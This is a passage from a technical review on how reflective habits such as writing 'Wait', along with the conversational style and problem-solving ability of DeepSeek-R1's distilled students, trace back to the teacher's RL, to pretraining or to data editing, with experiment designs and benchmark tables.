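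Liu and colleagues checked the method by taking a student distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and scoring its answers with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of the true teacher. Teacher sentences became the least common type, and student sentences became relatively common. The scores therefore reflect something about the true teacher, not just how any strong reasoning model differs from a weak one.

### Selecting data by teacher sentences

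If teacher sentences help students answer correctly, training on more of them should produce better students. Liu and colleagues tested this by taking questions with several answers from the same teacher and training on the answer with the most teacher sentences. No distilled student exists before training, so they identified these sentences using only the difference between $p^T$ and $p^S$. Across four teacher-student pairs, students trained on the selected answers averaged 1.7 to 2.5 points higher on four mathematics tests than students trained on randomly chosen answers.

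Most of the gain may come from length. With DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and Qwen3-4B-Base as the student, the average scores were:

| Answer kept for each question | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Most teacher sentences | 58.7 |
| Longest | 57.9 |
| Highest proportion of teacher sentences | 56.4 |
| Random | 56.2 |
| Fewest teacher sentences | 55.0 |

Choosing the longest answer, without considering teacher sentences, achieved 1.7 of the 2.5 points, while choosing the answer with the highest proportion of teacher sentences achieved only 0.2. Longer answers contain more sentences of every kind, so the experiment gives limited support to the idea that teacher sentences cause the improvement.

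Tiwari and colleagues also found an advantage for nearly the opposite rule. Among correct answers saved during a teacher's RL, those with the highest probability under the original student made better training data for mathematics than those with the highest probability under the teacher, by slightly more than one point. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, choosing answers by the original student's probabilities beat random choice in only some cases. Whether students learn more from unfamiliar text seems to depend on the data.

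Influence functions, another way to trace a model's output, estimate how the probability of an output would change if one training example had been given slightly more weight in training. Applied to one of R1's students, they could identify the traces among the 800,000 samples that made it more likely to write "Wait", but they could not show why the teacher wrote "Wait" in those traces. The teacher's RL updated the teacher's weights and is not among the student's training examples.

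### Why a teacher sentence may not come from RL

Provenance tracing goes back one step further, to the teacher, but it also stops before the teacher's RL, because the teacher's final score is the same whichever stage of its training made the sentence probable. A fourth model, the teacher's base model, can separate pretraining from everything that followed. If $p^B$ is its score for the sentence, then

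$$p^T-p^S=\underbrace{(p^T-p^B)}_{\text{teacher's post-training}}+\underbrace{(p^B-p^S)}_{\text{difference between base models}}$$

Here is an invented example in which the student also starts from a base model. The student's base gives a sentence a score of 0.05, the teacher's base 0.30 and the finished teacher 0.60. The contribution of post-training depends on whether one subtracts probabilities or their logarithms:

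| Step | Change in probability | Share | Change in log-probability | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Student's base to teacher's base | 0.25 | 45% | 1.79 | 72% |
| Teacher's base to finished teacher | 0.30 | 55% | 0.69 | 28% |
| Total | 0.55 | 100% | 2.48 | 100% |

Post-training is the larger source or much the smaller one, depending on whether changes are measured in probabilities or log probabilities. Probabilities are easier to relate to how often a sentence appears. Log probabilities match the loss used in fine-tuning, and the change for a whole answer is the sum of the changes for its tokens.

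Logarithms also have a theoretical connection to the reward. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, use a standard result about RL that maximizes a reward $r$ while penalizing distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If training reaches the best possible model $\pi^*$, then for any answer $y$ to a question $q$,

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid q)}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,r(q,y)-\log Z(q)$$

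where $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty and $Z(q)$ is the same for every answer to the question. The change in log-probability would then reveal how the reward ranked the answers. Real training stops before the optimum, and R1-Zero's reference model changed during training, so for R1 this is at most a rough guide.

Neither scale gives the single correct percentage, and the comparison is most useful in extreme cases. If the teacher's base model assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.60, post-training added little on either scale. If the base model assigns it about 0.05, nearly all of the difference arose after pretraining.

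Even then, post-training includes SFT as well as RL, and separating their effects requires a checkpoint from just before the RL stage. If that checkpoint gives the sentence a probability of 0.50, the RL that follows accounts for 0.10 of the 0.55 difference in probability, or 18%, but only 7% of the difference in log probability. For R1's main teacher, that checkpoint is Dev1, whose SFT data already reflected R1-Zero's RL.

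Comparing only two checkpoints can also miss changes that happened between them. For *Waypoint-OPD*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) saved a Qwen3-4B teacher before RL, at step 600 and at step 1,200. The early and late changes in log-probability always add up to the total change, but they can have opposite signs. If the probability of "Wait" rose from 0.05 to 0.40 and then fell to 0.20, a comparison of the endpoints would show a fourfold rise and miss the decline. When training students, they gave less weight to changes that had partly reversed, and these students outscored students that learned from the endpoints alone.

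Each model scores a sentence given all the text before it, which the distilled student wrote, and adding more checkpoints does not change this. By the hundredth sentence, that text includes a long stretch of careful checking, so even a base model may predict more of the same. Its score would then be high although it would rarely start reasoning this way on its own, and researchers would attribute to the base model a habit that RL had made common. They can reduce this problem by examining early sentences, or by letting the base model answer the questions itself and counting how often the habit appears.

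### The checkpoints DeepSeek released

For the original R1, the relevant public checkpoints are V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. V3-Base and R1-Zero differ only by RL, so comparing them shows what RL can do to this base model. But R1-Zero influenced the students only indirectly.

Comparing V3-Base with R1 mixes the effects of fine-tuning on the 800,000 samples with those of the final RL stage. R1-Zero and R1 are not consecutive checkpoints, so comparing them does not isolate a single stage either. Isolating one RL stage of R1 would require comparing Dev1 with Dev2, or Dev3 with R1, but the Dev checkpoints are not public.

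This also affects Liu and colleagues' results. Dev2 generated most of the 7B student's traces, but Liu and colleagues could not have used it to score the student's answers. If they used the finished R1, its scores reflected an RL stage that had not shaped the student's data.

### Training students for comparison

Tracing can show which models assign a higher probability to a sentence. To find out what the student would have done without some part of its training, researchers have to train another student. Several designs are available, but none separates all the sources.

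| Comparison | What it can isolate | What it leaves mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Students of one teacher before and after RL | The effect of that RL on the student | Whether RL created the habit or made it more common |
| Students of unrelated teachers | Whether the choice of teacher matters | The teachers' pretraining, SFT and RL |
| The same answers with and without traces | The effect of training on written reasoning | Everything that shaped the reasoning |
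| One base model after distillation and after its own RL | Whether the student needs a teacher to acquire the habit | Which part of the teacher's training supplied it |
| Different base models with one teacher | The influence of the student's starting model | Everything on the teacher's side |

### Teachers before and after RL

This design comes closest to the counterfactual definition of an RL-originated behavior. It requires identical students, identical questions, equal amounts of training text, and unedited traces. According to *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025), developers commonly have other language models correct the grammar of traces and rearrange their steps into a consistent format. Such editing could erase a difference caused by RL or, if only one set of traces is edited, create a difference that RL did not cause.

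Using several checkpoints from one RL run is better still, because a researcher can then see whether a habit grows in the students as it grows in the teacher. In *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026), students learned from checkpoints 50 to 250 of a teacher's RL, and their accuracy generally rose with later checkpoints before leveling off. In a parallel series from SFT, the choice of checkpoint made little difference, which makes the series a valuable control because it shows that more training of the teacher doesn't always produce a better student. But these results concern accuracy rather than habits of reasoning, and they may not carry over to students fine-tuned on traces, because the students in this study learned by on-policy distillation.

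Tiwari and colleagues' data would allow a similar experiment with ordinary fine-tuning. Their published comparison can't isolate the effect of early checkpoints, because the students of one finished mathematics teacher had 57,380 training examples, while those trained on random correct answers from the whole run had 10,897. But the saved answers are public, and each is labeled with the RL step at which the teacher wrote it. A researcher could group them by step, draw equal numbers of correct answers from each group and fine-tune a student on each set. Most problems came up only about once in the 234 steps, so the groups would contain different problems, but with many problems in random order, those differences should largely even out. Tiwari and colleagues suggest using answers from successive stages in future work, though their aim is to train better students.

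One of their students can also be used to separate the effect of RL from the teacher's other influences. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Base, the same model that they turned into a mathematics teacher using RL alone. The difference between base models in the four-model formula is therefore zero, and the teacher had no SFT to account for. If the teacher assigns a sentence a higher probability than the original student does, RL must be responsible, so provenance tracing on this pair would measure RL's contribution directly. However, the teacher's answers were limited to 3,072 tokens, so the pair could not reveal habits that appear only in very long traces.

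A teacher usually solves more problems after RL, and its students may improve for that reason alone. *Train4Merge* (2026) addresses this by comparing SFT and RL teachers with similar scores, again using on-policy distillation to train the students. On one set of tasks, the SFT teacher scored 22.79% and its best student 19.94%, while the RL teacher scored 23.36% and its best student 24.22%. A narrower comparison uses RL for both teachers and changes only the reward, as *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* does with a length penalty. This can link a habit to one part of the reward.

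Feng and colleagues isolate the effect of RL by comparing a teacher before and after that stage. The student, which is larger than the teacher, writes an answer and is rewarded for each token according to the teacher's log-probability after RL minus its log-probability before. This favors tokens that RL made more probable and cancels out the teacher's earlier preferences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B started at 56.7% on AIME24. Imitating the smaller teacher lowered its score to about 50%, while learning only from the change raised it to 63.1%. The teacher's final probabilities evidently mixed the useful effects of RL with the limitations of a small model. Ordinary traces contain the same mixture, and a student that learns from text alone cannot subtract the earlier preferences.

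### Unrelated teachers

Comparing teachers from different developers is easier, but it reveals little about RL. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) collected 8,100 successful records of computer tasks from each teacher, using a common set of tasks, and trained the same student models on them. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best of the teachers at solving tasks, but its records were the worst training data. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the student of Kimi-K3 had a median reasoning length of 4,109 tokens, close to its teacher's 3,764, but did not inherit its teacher's advantage in performance.

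Both experiments show that a teacher's score poorly predicts what its students will learn. The experiments can't show that the length or usefulness of the text came from RL, because the teachers also differed in pretraining and supervised data. To test that, researchers would first need to find teachers that share a base model.

### Changing the student's training

To test whether students need to see the reasoning, researchers can train one student on a teacher's complete outputs and another on only the final answers from those same outputs. If only the first student checks its work, the reasoning text is responsible. But RL shaped both the teacher's reasoning and its final answers, so the result doesn't show whether the checking came from the teacher's RL.

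The student trained on traces also gets far more text from the same number of examples, because a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning before it. That student may therefore move further from its starting model. A useful third group would train on equally long traces from a source that had no reasoning RL. If that group acquired the same habit, long traces would be a better explanation than RL.

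Researchers can also leave out the teacher and apply RL directly to the student's base model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained by RL and with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was distilled from the same base, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The distilled student stayed above the base model at every $k$, which the researchers take as a sign that it learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher. This comparison separates the effects of distillation from those of RL on the base model. But the teacher had a much larger base model and much longer RL training, and either could be the source of the new ways of reasoning.

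If RL alone gives the student's base model a habit, the habit can arise without a teacher, but the distilled student may still have learned it from its teacher. If RL doesn't produce the habit, the result is also hard to interpret, because the training may have been too short or the problems too easy.

Varying the base model while keeping the teacher fixed tests what the student itself contributes. DeepSeek's six students approximate this design, since all learned from the same 800,000 samples. A habit that appears in all six students but in none of their starting models probably comes from the samples or the fine-tuning. A habit that appears only in the Qwen students more likely depends on Qwen's pretraining. The six also differ in other ways, so these comparisons are only suggestive. Fine-tuning several base models of similar size with the same settings would give clearer results.

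The most informative experiment would train each of several base models on outputs from teachers before and after RL. Switching to the teacher with RL might, for example, raise the use of "Wait" from two to eight times per answer in one student and from zero to one in another. The size of RL's effect would then depend on the student's base model, and a single percentage for RL's contribution to distilled students would be misleading.

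## Reflection, backtracking and the conversational voice

R1's students check their work and backtrack in a chatty first person. The word "Wait" is part of both their reasoning and their conversational style. Because it is easy to count, much of the evidence about where reflection comes from is only about the use of that word.

### R1-Zero's curves

R1-Zero is the best evidence that RL can produce reflection, because it had no supervised fine-tuning that could have taught it to reflect. *DeepSeek-R1* tracks ten reflective words, merged from three experts' suggestions: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their use rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" appeared only occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, then surged after step 8,000 of a 10,400-step run.

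DeepSeek also published an example from an intermediate version of the model. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started the derivation again. DeepSeek concluded that the right incentives can lead a model to develop strategies that nobody taught it.

But longer answers may explain much of the rise in the ten words, since "but", "however" and "check" turn up in any long solution. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave V3-Base and the finished R1-Zero 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. Correct answers averaged 621 characters for V3-Base and 4,965 for R1-Zero, about eight times as long. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, length alone could account for a five- to sevenfold rise. Length explains the rise in "wait" less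 well, because a word that was nearly absent before would still be rare in answers eight times as long.

### Reflection before RL

Several groups had noticed that small models used in attempts to reproduce R1-Zero already wrote reflective words before any RL. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran V3-Base on the 500 problems with the template DeepSeek had used in training, and found a fair amount of reflection there too. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, V3-Base described an awkward silence and then wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." R1-Zero, which was trained from V3-Base, reflected more often.

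Their count covers something different from DeepSeek's. They left "wait" out of their keywords because it produced too many false positives, keeping only more specific terms such as "recheck" and "think again". They also had a language model judge whether each answer contained reflection, and counted an answer only if both methods agreed. A problem counted as showing reflection if at least one of its eight answers did. This lenient threshold is suited to finding out whether the habit exists, but is little help in estimating how often a single answer would contain it.

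The wording differed between model families. Qwen2.5 models often wrote "double-check" and "re-evaluate", Llama models tended to write "think again", and the DeepSeek models never used "re-evaluate". Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that differences in pretraining data caused this. A student could therefore have had its own phrases for introducing a check before it was trained on any of R1's traces.

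*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from Essential AI, tested models for reflection at successive points in pretraining. Ordinary test questions elicit little reflection, so the researchers supplied reasoning that led to a wrong answer and measured whether the model could still solve the task. In the self-reflection version, the faulty reasoning was the model's own, and they added "Wait," at the end, after which the model could admit the mistake and correct it. They observed reflection consistently during pretraining.

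This is good evidence that a pretrained model can use an expression of doubt. However, the researchers wrote the "Wait," themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the model would have expressed doubt at that point on its own.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, widened the question to four behaviors in Qwen and Llama models: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) defines verification as systematically checking intermediate results, backtracking as identifying an error and revising the method, and subgoal setting as breaking a problem into manageable steps. It replaced backward chaining, or working back from the goal, with the enumeration of cases because backward chaining didn't suit the problems in that study. Gandhi and colleagues argue that a model's ability to improve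 through its own attempts depends on whether it already shows such behaviors. If they are right, pretraining affects both the style of the traces and how much RL can achieve.

### Does RL amplify what is already there?

These findings would fit together if pretraining supplies reflection and RL makes it more common. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, tested this for "wait" across 120 models, mostly by counting the word in answers to the 500 problems in MATH-500. Many of the models had gone through zero-RL, which is RL applied directly to a base model, as in R1-Zero.

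Eighteen zero-RL runs started from base models that practically never wrote the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. Other openers such as "hmm" and "let me check" did not take its place. The results were different when the model already used the word:

| Model | Before this RL | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens before | After |
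|---|---|---:|---:|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Base without the word | 0 | <0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base without the word | <0.01 | 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Base without the word | <0.01 | 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | Base with the word | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Base with the word | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Fine-tuned first | 3.77 | 6.65 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think | Fine-tuned first | 3.86 | 4.52 |
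| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | Fine-tuned first | 4.52 | 4.23 |

OLMo-3 is especially informative because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. After ordinary pretraining, the model wrote "wait" about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. The rate rose to 4.03 during mid-training, a later stage that uses a smaller, more selective set of text, which for OLMo-3 included reasoning traces. RL then multiplied the rate, but the model had probably already learned the habit from those traces.

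The example also shows that pretraining and RL are not fully separate sources. If an RL-trained model wrote the traces in OLMo-3's mid-training data, the base model's "wait" comes from another model's RL. The same problem will affect more students in future. All four of the recent Qwen3.5 base models that Kou and colleagues tested already wrote "wait" between 0.93 and 1.96 times per 1,000 tokens.

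RL does not always amplify an existing habit, either. Kou and colleagues ran their own version of GRPO for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. "Wait" fell to 0.81 times its original rate, whereas the developers' run had raised it to 1.58 times at a comparable point. Adding a small penalty gave an inconclusive result. An existing habit seems to be almost necessary for RL to make "wait" common, but whether that happens depends on the training recipe.

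General-Reasoner was the one exception among the 18 runs. Its base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly to correct itself. Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on the same base barely changed the rate, from 0.02 to 0.03. Zhang, Lu and colleagues found a much larger rise in this model with yet another recipe, on harder problems. Qwen3-4B-Base may have had the habit in a latent form, since its pretraining included a stage with more reasoning text and synthetic data.

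V3-Base may be a similar case. It occasionally wrote "Wait", and R1-Zero's RL run was very large. RL can only reinforce text that the model produces, so a larger run gives more chances to reinforce rare expressions. R1-Zero's training used 512 answers per step, or about 4.1 million in the first 8,000 steps. An expression found in one answer in 10,000 would have appeared about 410 times in those steps, compared with about 20 times in a 400-step run with the same batch size.

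On this account, pretraining supplied the word "wait" and RL made it common in R1-Zero. This fits both DeepSeek's curves and the answers from V3-Base, but it is an extrapolation, because the largest zero-RL models Kou and colleagues studied had 32 billion parameters, while V3-Base has 671 billion.

RL after fine-tuning is the more relevant comparison for the students, because their main teacher, Dev2, was trained on the cold-start data before its own RL. In the table's three comparable models, RL changed the rate of "wait" by less than a factor of two, and in one the rate fell slightly. If RL affected Dev2 similarly, most of the frequency of "Wait" in the students' data was already present after the cold-start stage, which combined R1-Zero's style with the editors' preferences. DeepSeek has not published the counts for Dev1 or Dev2 that would settle this.

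### What a "Wait" signals

A count of words can't distinguish useful doubt from a verbal tic. Kou and colleagues therefore gave models two versions of the start of a solution, one correct and one with an arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether a "wait" followed within two sentences. Let $H$ be the share of faulty versions that led to a "wait" and $F$ the share of correct ones. Two standard measures from signal detection theory are

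$$d' = z(H)-z(F), \qquad c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that the word separates errors from correct steps more reliably. A lower $c$ means that the model writes it more readily, whether or not there is an error.

In the OLMo-3 base model, "wait" followed 47.1% of the faulty beginnings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After RL, it followed 73.7% and 25.4%. $d'$ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, while $c$ fell from 0.46 to 0.01. RL made the word a better sign of an error but also produced more false alarms. If one step in ten contained an error, only about 24% of the "waits" after RL would follow one, compared with 21% in the base model.

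This is stronger evidence for a contribution from RL than the rise in frequency, because the model's use of the word came to depend more closely on whether something had gone wrong. RL changed this dependence much less when OLMo-3 had been fine-tuned first. The test covers only inserted arithmetic errors, and real mistakes in a long proof may be harder to notice.

Frequent reflection doesn't guarantee better answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues took problems on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective answers were no more accurate than the others. Reflection could still be useful, since a model may reflect precisely when an attempt is going badly. It may also have helped R1-Zero explore different solutions during training.

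Studies that use language models to identify reflection can also get the direction of a change wrong. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after RL. After weighting for how the sentences were selected, the experts' labels implied that revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences. Labels from one language-model judge showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while those from a second judge showed a rise, as the experts' labels had.

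### The voice and the reasoning move

The origin of R1's conversational style is better documented than the origin of its reflection. The style comes from DeepSeek's editing of the cold-start data. DeepSeek chose it because users find it more engaging, but warns that it may lead them to trust the model more than they should.

The published training samples support this account. A trace for a programming task opens with "Okay, I need to create a Python class", and a trace for a poem opens with "Okay, I need to help the user". "Hmm" appears later in both. The first trace probably came from Dev2 and the second from V3, which was following instructions about tone. Because both traces have the same voice, DeepSeek's editing and instructions explain it better than the reward for correct programs does.

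A model can also recheck its work without sounding conversational. R1-Zero did so before anyone had given it a conversational style, and much of its published "aha moment" reads like a textbook, with phrases such as "We started with the equation". If an annotator added "Wait" to such a passage, counts of the word would rise even though the model had not checked its work any more often.

An experiment by Kou and colleagues comes close to separating the word from its use. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the starting model for R1's smallest student, on correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". For comparison, they trained other copies on the same solutions with "Next," in its place, or with no opener. Training on just 64 solutions made the model write "wait" 1.6 times per 1,000 tokens, and training on 512 raised the rate to 7.52.

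They then applied RL to the model trained on 512 solutions. After 400 steps, "wait" did not appear once in more than three million tokens of output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6% and the average answer had shrunk from 2,466 tokens to 767. Nearly half of the original answers had hit the length limit and received no reward, so RL might have removed the word by favoring shorter answers, but it disappeared just as completely when Kou and colleagues raised the limit from 3,072 tokens to 8,192. A model that had learned "Next," in place of "wait" reached similar accuracy without ever using "wait".

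RL evidently doesn't preserve a reflective voice unless it is useful. In these short solutions, "Wait," added little, and the model did better without it. This result doesn't hold for every student of a reasoning model. DeepScaleR and Light-R1 had both learned from full reasoning traces before RL, and both used "wait" slightly more after it. Perhaps long traces teach the word together with useful checking, while the 512 short solutions taught only the word. Kou and colleagues don't establish the separate effects of the source and the training recipe.

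### Students copy the text they train on

A student learns to reflect from the traces it sees, whatever the teacher's history. Kou and colleagues found 14 models that had been trained on reasoning traces and whose base models did not use "wait". Of these, 13 adopted the word, and the median rate across the group was 3.54 uses per 1,000 tokens.

The cleanest comparison is between two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, which itself almost never wrote "wait". R1's own 32B Qwen student, trained by distillation, wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 89.5% of the MATH-500 problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which learned through its own RL, solved 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens, compared with about 7,700 times at the distilled student's rate. Pretraining and the need to solve mathematics problems are therefore unlikely sources of the student's "wait". R1's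 traces are the obvious source, though the comparison can't show which part of R1's training put the word into them.

Students can pick up other words in the same way. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B was the one model of the 14 that did not adopt "wait" to the same degree, writing it only 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. It opened its sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a student's way of expressing doubt follows the one in its training traces.

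Traces with little reflection can also remove the habit. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the products of chemical reactions. Their teacher, Kimi K3, wrote traces for 40,000 reactions. They counted a fixed list of backtracking phrases, including "wait", "actually" and "alternatively", before and after fine-tuning:

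| Source of the traces | Traces with any backtracking | Phrases per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 100% | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3's training traces | 10.6% | 0.23 |
| Student after fine-tuning | 12.6% | 0.27 |
| Student after further training on its own answers | 14.6% | 0.33 |

The starting model's traces averaged 3,934 tokens, while the student's were usually a few hundred, so fewer of the student's traces would contain a backtracking phrase even if such phrases were equally frequent per token. But their rate per 1,000 tokens also fell by a factor of more than 40, and the student came to resemble its training text far more than it resembled the starting model.

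Aneesh and colleagues call Qwen3-8B the base model, but they almost certainly started from the finished version, which had already learned from a larger reasoning model, rather than the pretrained base. Their starting model backtracked in every trace. Kou and colleagues found no "wait" in the pretrained base's answers, compared with 3.93 per 1,000 tokens in the finished Qwen3-8B. The chemistry experiment therefore shows one round of distillation removing a habit that an earlier round had probably taught. A student that inherits reflection from an RL-trained teacher can lose it through ordinary fine-tuning, at least on the task used for that fine-tuning. Aneesh and colleagues did not test whether the student still backtracked on mathematics.

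The low rate in Kimi K3's traces does not measure how it normally reasons, because Aneesh and colleagues showed it the correct product and asked for a concise trace under fixed headings. They note that either choice could have suppressed backtracking and that they did not separate the two effects. They also did not check their phrase counts against human labels. These caveats limit any claim about Kimi K3, but they strengthen the point that a teacher's inclination to backtrack, whether from RL or anything else, reaches the student only if the developer's prompt lets it appear in the text.

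The student could still produce the phrases when prompted. Asking it to consider alternatives raised its backtracking from 0.27 to 0.66 phrases per 1,000 tokens but did not improve its accuracy. When the researchers told it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the student backtracked far more. It then abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers, depending on the stage of training, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues suspect that the student cannot judge when a revision is needed, a skill its training traces seldom demonstrated.

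This suggests a limit to the finding in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* that a trace's structure matters more to students than the correctness of each step. Phrases of doubt are part of that structure, and a student can learn them easily. To learn when doubt is justified, it probably also needs examples in which something in the reasoning prompts the doubt.

### Evidence from inside the models

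*From Emergence to Control* (2025) compared R1's 1.5B student with a pretrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size on MATH-500. The pretrained model reflected much less often, but its hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text at each layer, already differed between reflective and non-reflective passages. The model could apparently represent the difference before it had much tendency to reflect, which suggests that distillation does more than teach students new phrases.

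The study names Qwen2.5-1.5B as the student's starting model, whereas DeepSeek lists the mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Some of the difference in how often the two models reflect could therefore come from Qwen's additional mathematics training. This doesn't affect the finding about hidden states, which concerns only the pretrained model.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) identifies a direction (a particular pattern of change in the hidden states) in a Llama base model that causes backtracking in a distilled version of the model. Fine-tuning on traces thus seems to repurpose something the model had already learned in pretraining. If so, a student could learn to backtrack from relatively few examples, because it would not have to learn the whole mechanism from scratch.

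*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) expresses a similar idea in its title. This agrees with the finding by Zhang, Lu and colleagues that a base model needs only a few of an RL-trained model's token choices to gain most of the benefit, and with the change in OLMo-3's use of "wait". In each case, the base model had much of the ability, and later training improved its timing.

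A student would have to learn good timing from the traces. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a student learns to give importance to the same sentences as its teacher. It looked for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. These often state a plan or express doubt, as in "Wait, I made a mistake".

Their method relies on attention, which lets a model draw on earlier text as it processes each new token. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern. Hartman and colleagues selected the heads that repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences, then scored each sentence by how much attention those heads gave it from later parts of the trace. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a student of R1, and the new student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models processed the same 128 teacher traces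 for each of two tests.

| Measure of agreement with the teacher | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rank correlation, mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Rank correlation, general knowledge | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, mathematics | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of top five sentences, general knowledge | 0.23 | 0.31 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that both models ranked all the sentences in the same order. The overlap is the number of sentences on both top-five lists divided by the number on at least one of them. An overlap of 0.33 corresponds to about 2.5 shared sentences out of five, and 0.41 to about 2.9.

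Hartman and colleagues conclude that the student inherits the teacher's anchors. The table supports a weaker claim, since most of the agreement was there before distillation. Pretraining may already teach models to attend to sentences that state a plan or point out a mistake, and such sentences may stand out in the text anyway. Distillation increased the agreement slightly, but Hartman and colleagues did not compare this student with one trained on equally long text from another source, so the increase may come from practice with long solutions rather than from anything particular to this teacher.

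## Problem-solving ability

R1's students solve far more hard problems than ordinary chat models. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on the mathematics competition AIME 2024, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The students were trained only on text, whereas their main teacher was also trained by reinforcement learning on problems. DeepSeek tested whether a student would do as well if trained by reinforcement learning instead.

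### Distillation against RL on the student

For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B by RL on mathematics, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. At 512 answers per step, the model made over five million attempts. R1's 32B student started from the same base model but learned only from the 800,000 samples. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct, with LiveCodeBench covering programming-competition problems:

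| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Its own RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

This is the difference between solving about 14 and about 22 of AIME's 30 problems. DeepSeek's RL was not unusually weak, since QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Qwen's developers, scored a similar 50.0%.

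The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's RL, because the distilled student also benefited from the teacher having different pretraining and about 20 times as many parameters. The teacher's traces could therefore contain mathematics that Qwen2.5-32B would never have found by itself.

Other scores suggest, however, that the teacher's size and pretraining were not enough for it to write solutions of this quality, and that RL could provide the further training it needed. DeepSeek-V3, the chat model built on the same base as the teacher, scored 39.2% on AIME, far below the 32B student. RL raised that base's score from 15.6% to 77.9% during R1-Zero's training.

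RL on small models gives mixed results. In DeepSeek's early experiments, a 7B model and a 16B model did not improve meaningfully on AIME, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. RL worked better on Qwen2-Math-7B, which DeepSeek chose because it was released before o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the ordinary instruction-trained version. The model's earlier specialization in mathematics may have helped. R1's 7B student, which started from the next generation of the same series, reached 55.5% on AIME 2024.

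### What each stage of R1's training added

The scores of R1's intermediate checkpoints provide a closer test, because all of them share one base model. Dev1 was trained on the cold-start traces. Dev2 is Dev1 after RL, and it generated the reasoning traces for the students. Dev3 was trained on the same 800,000 samples as the students, and R1 is Dev3 after the final RL stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
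|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
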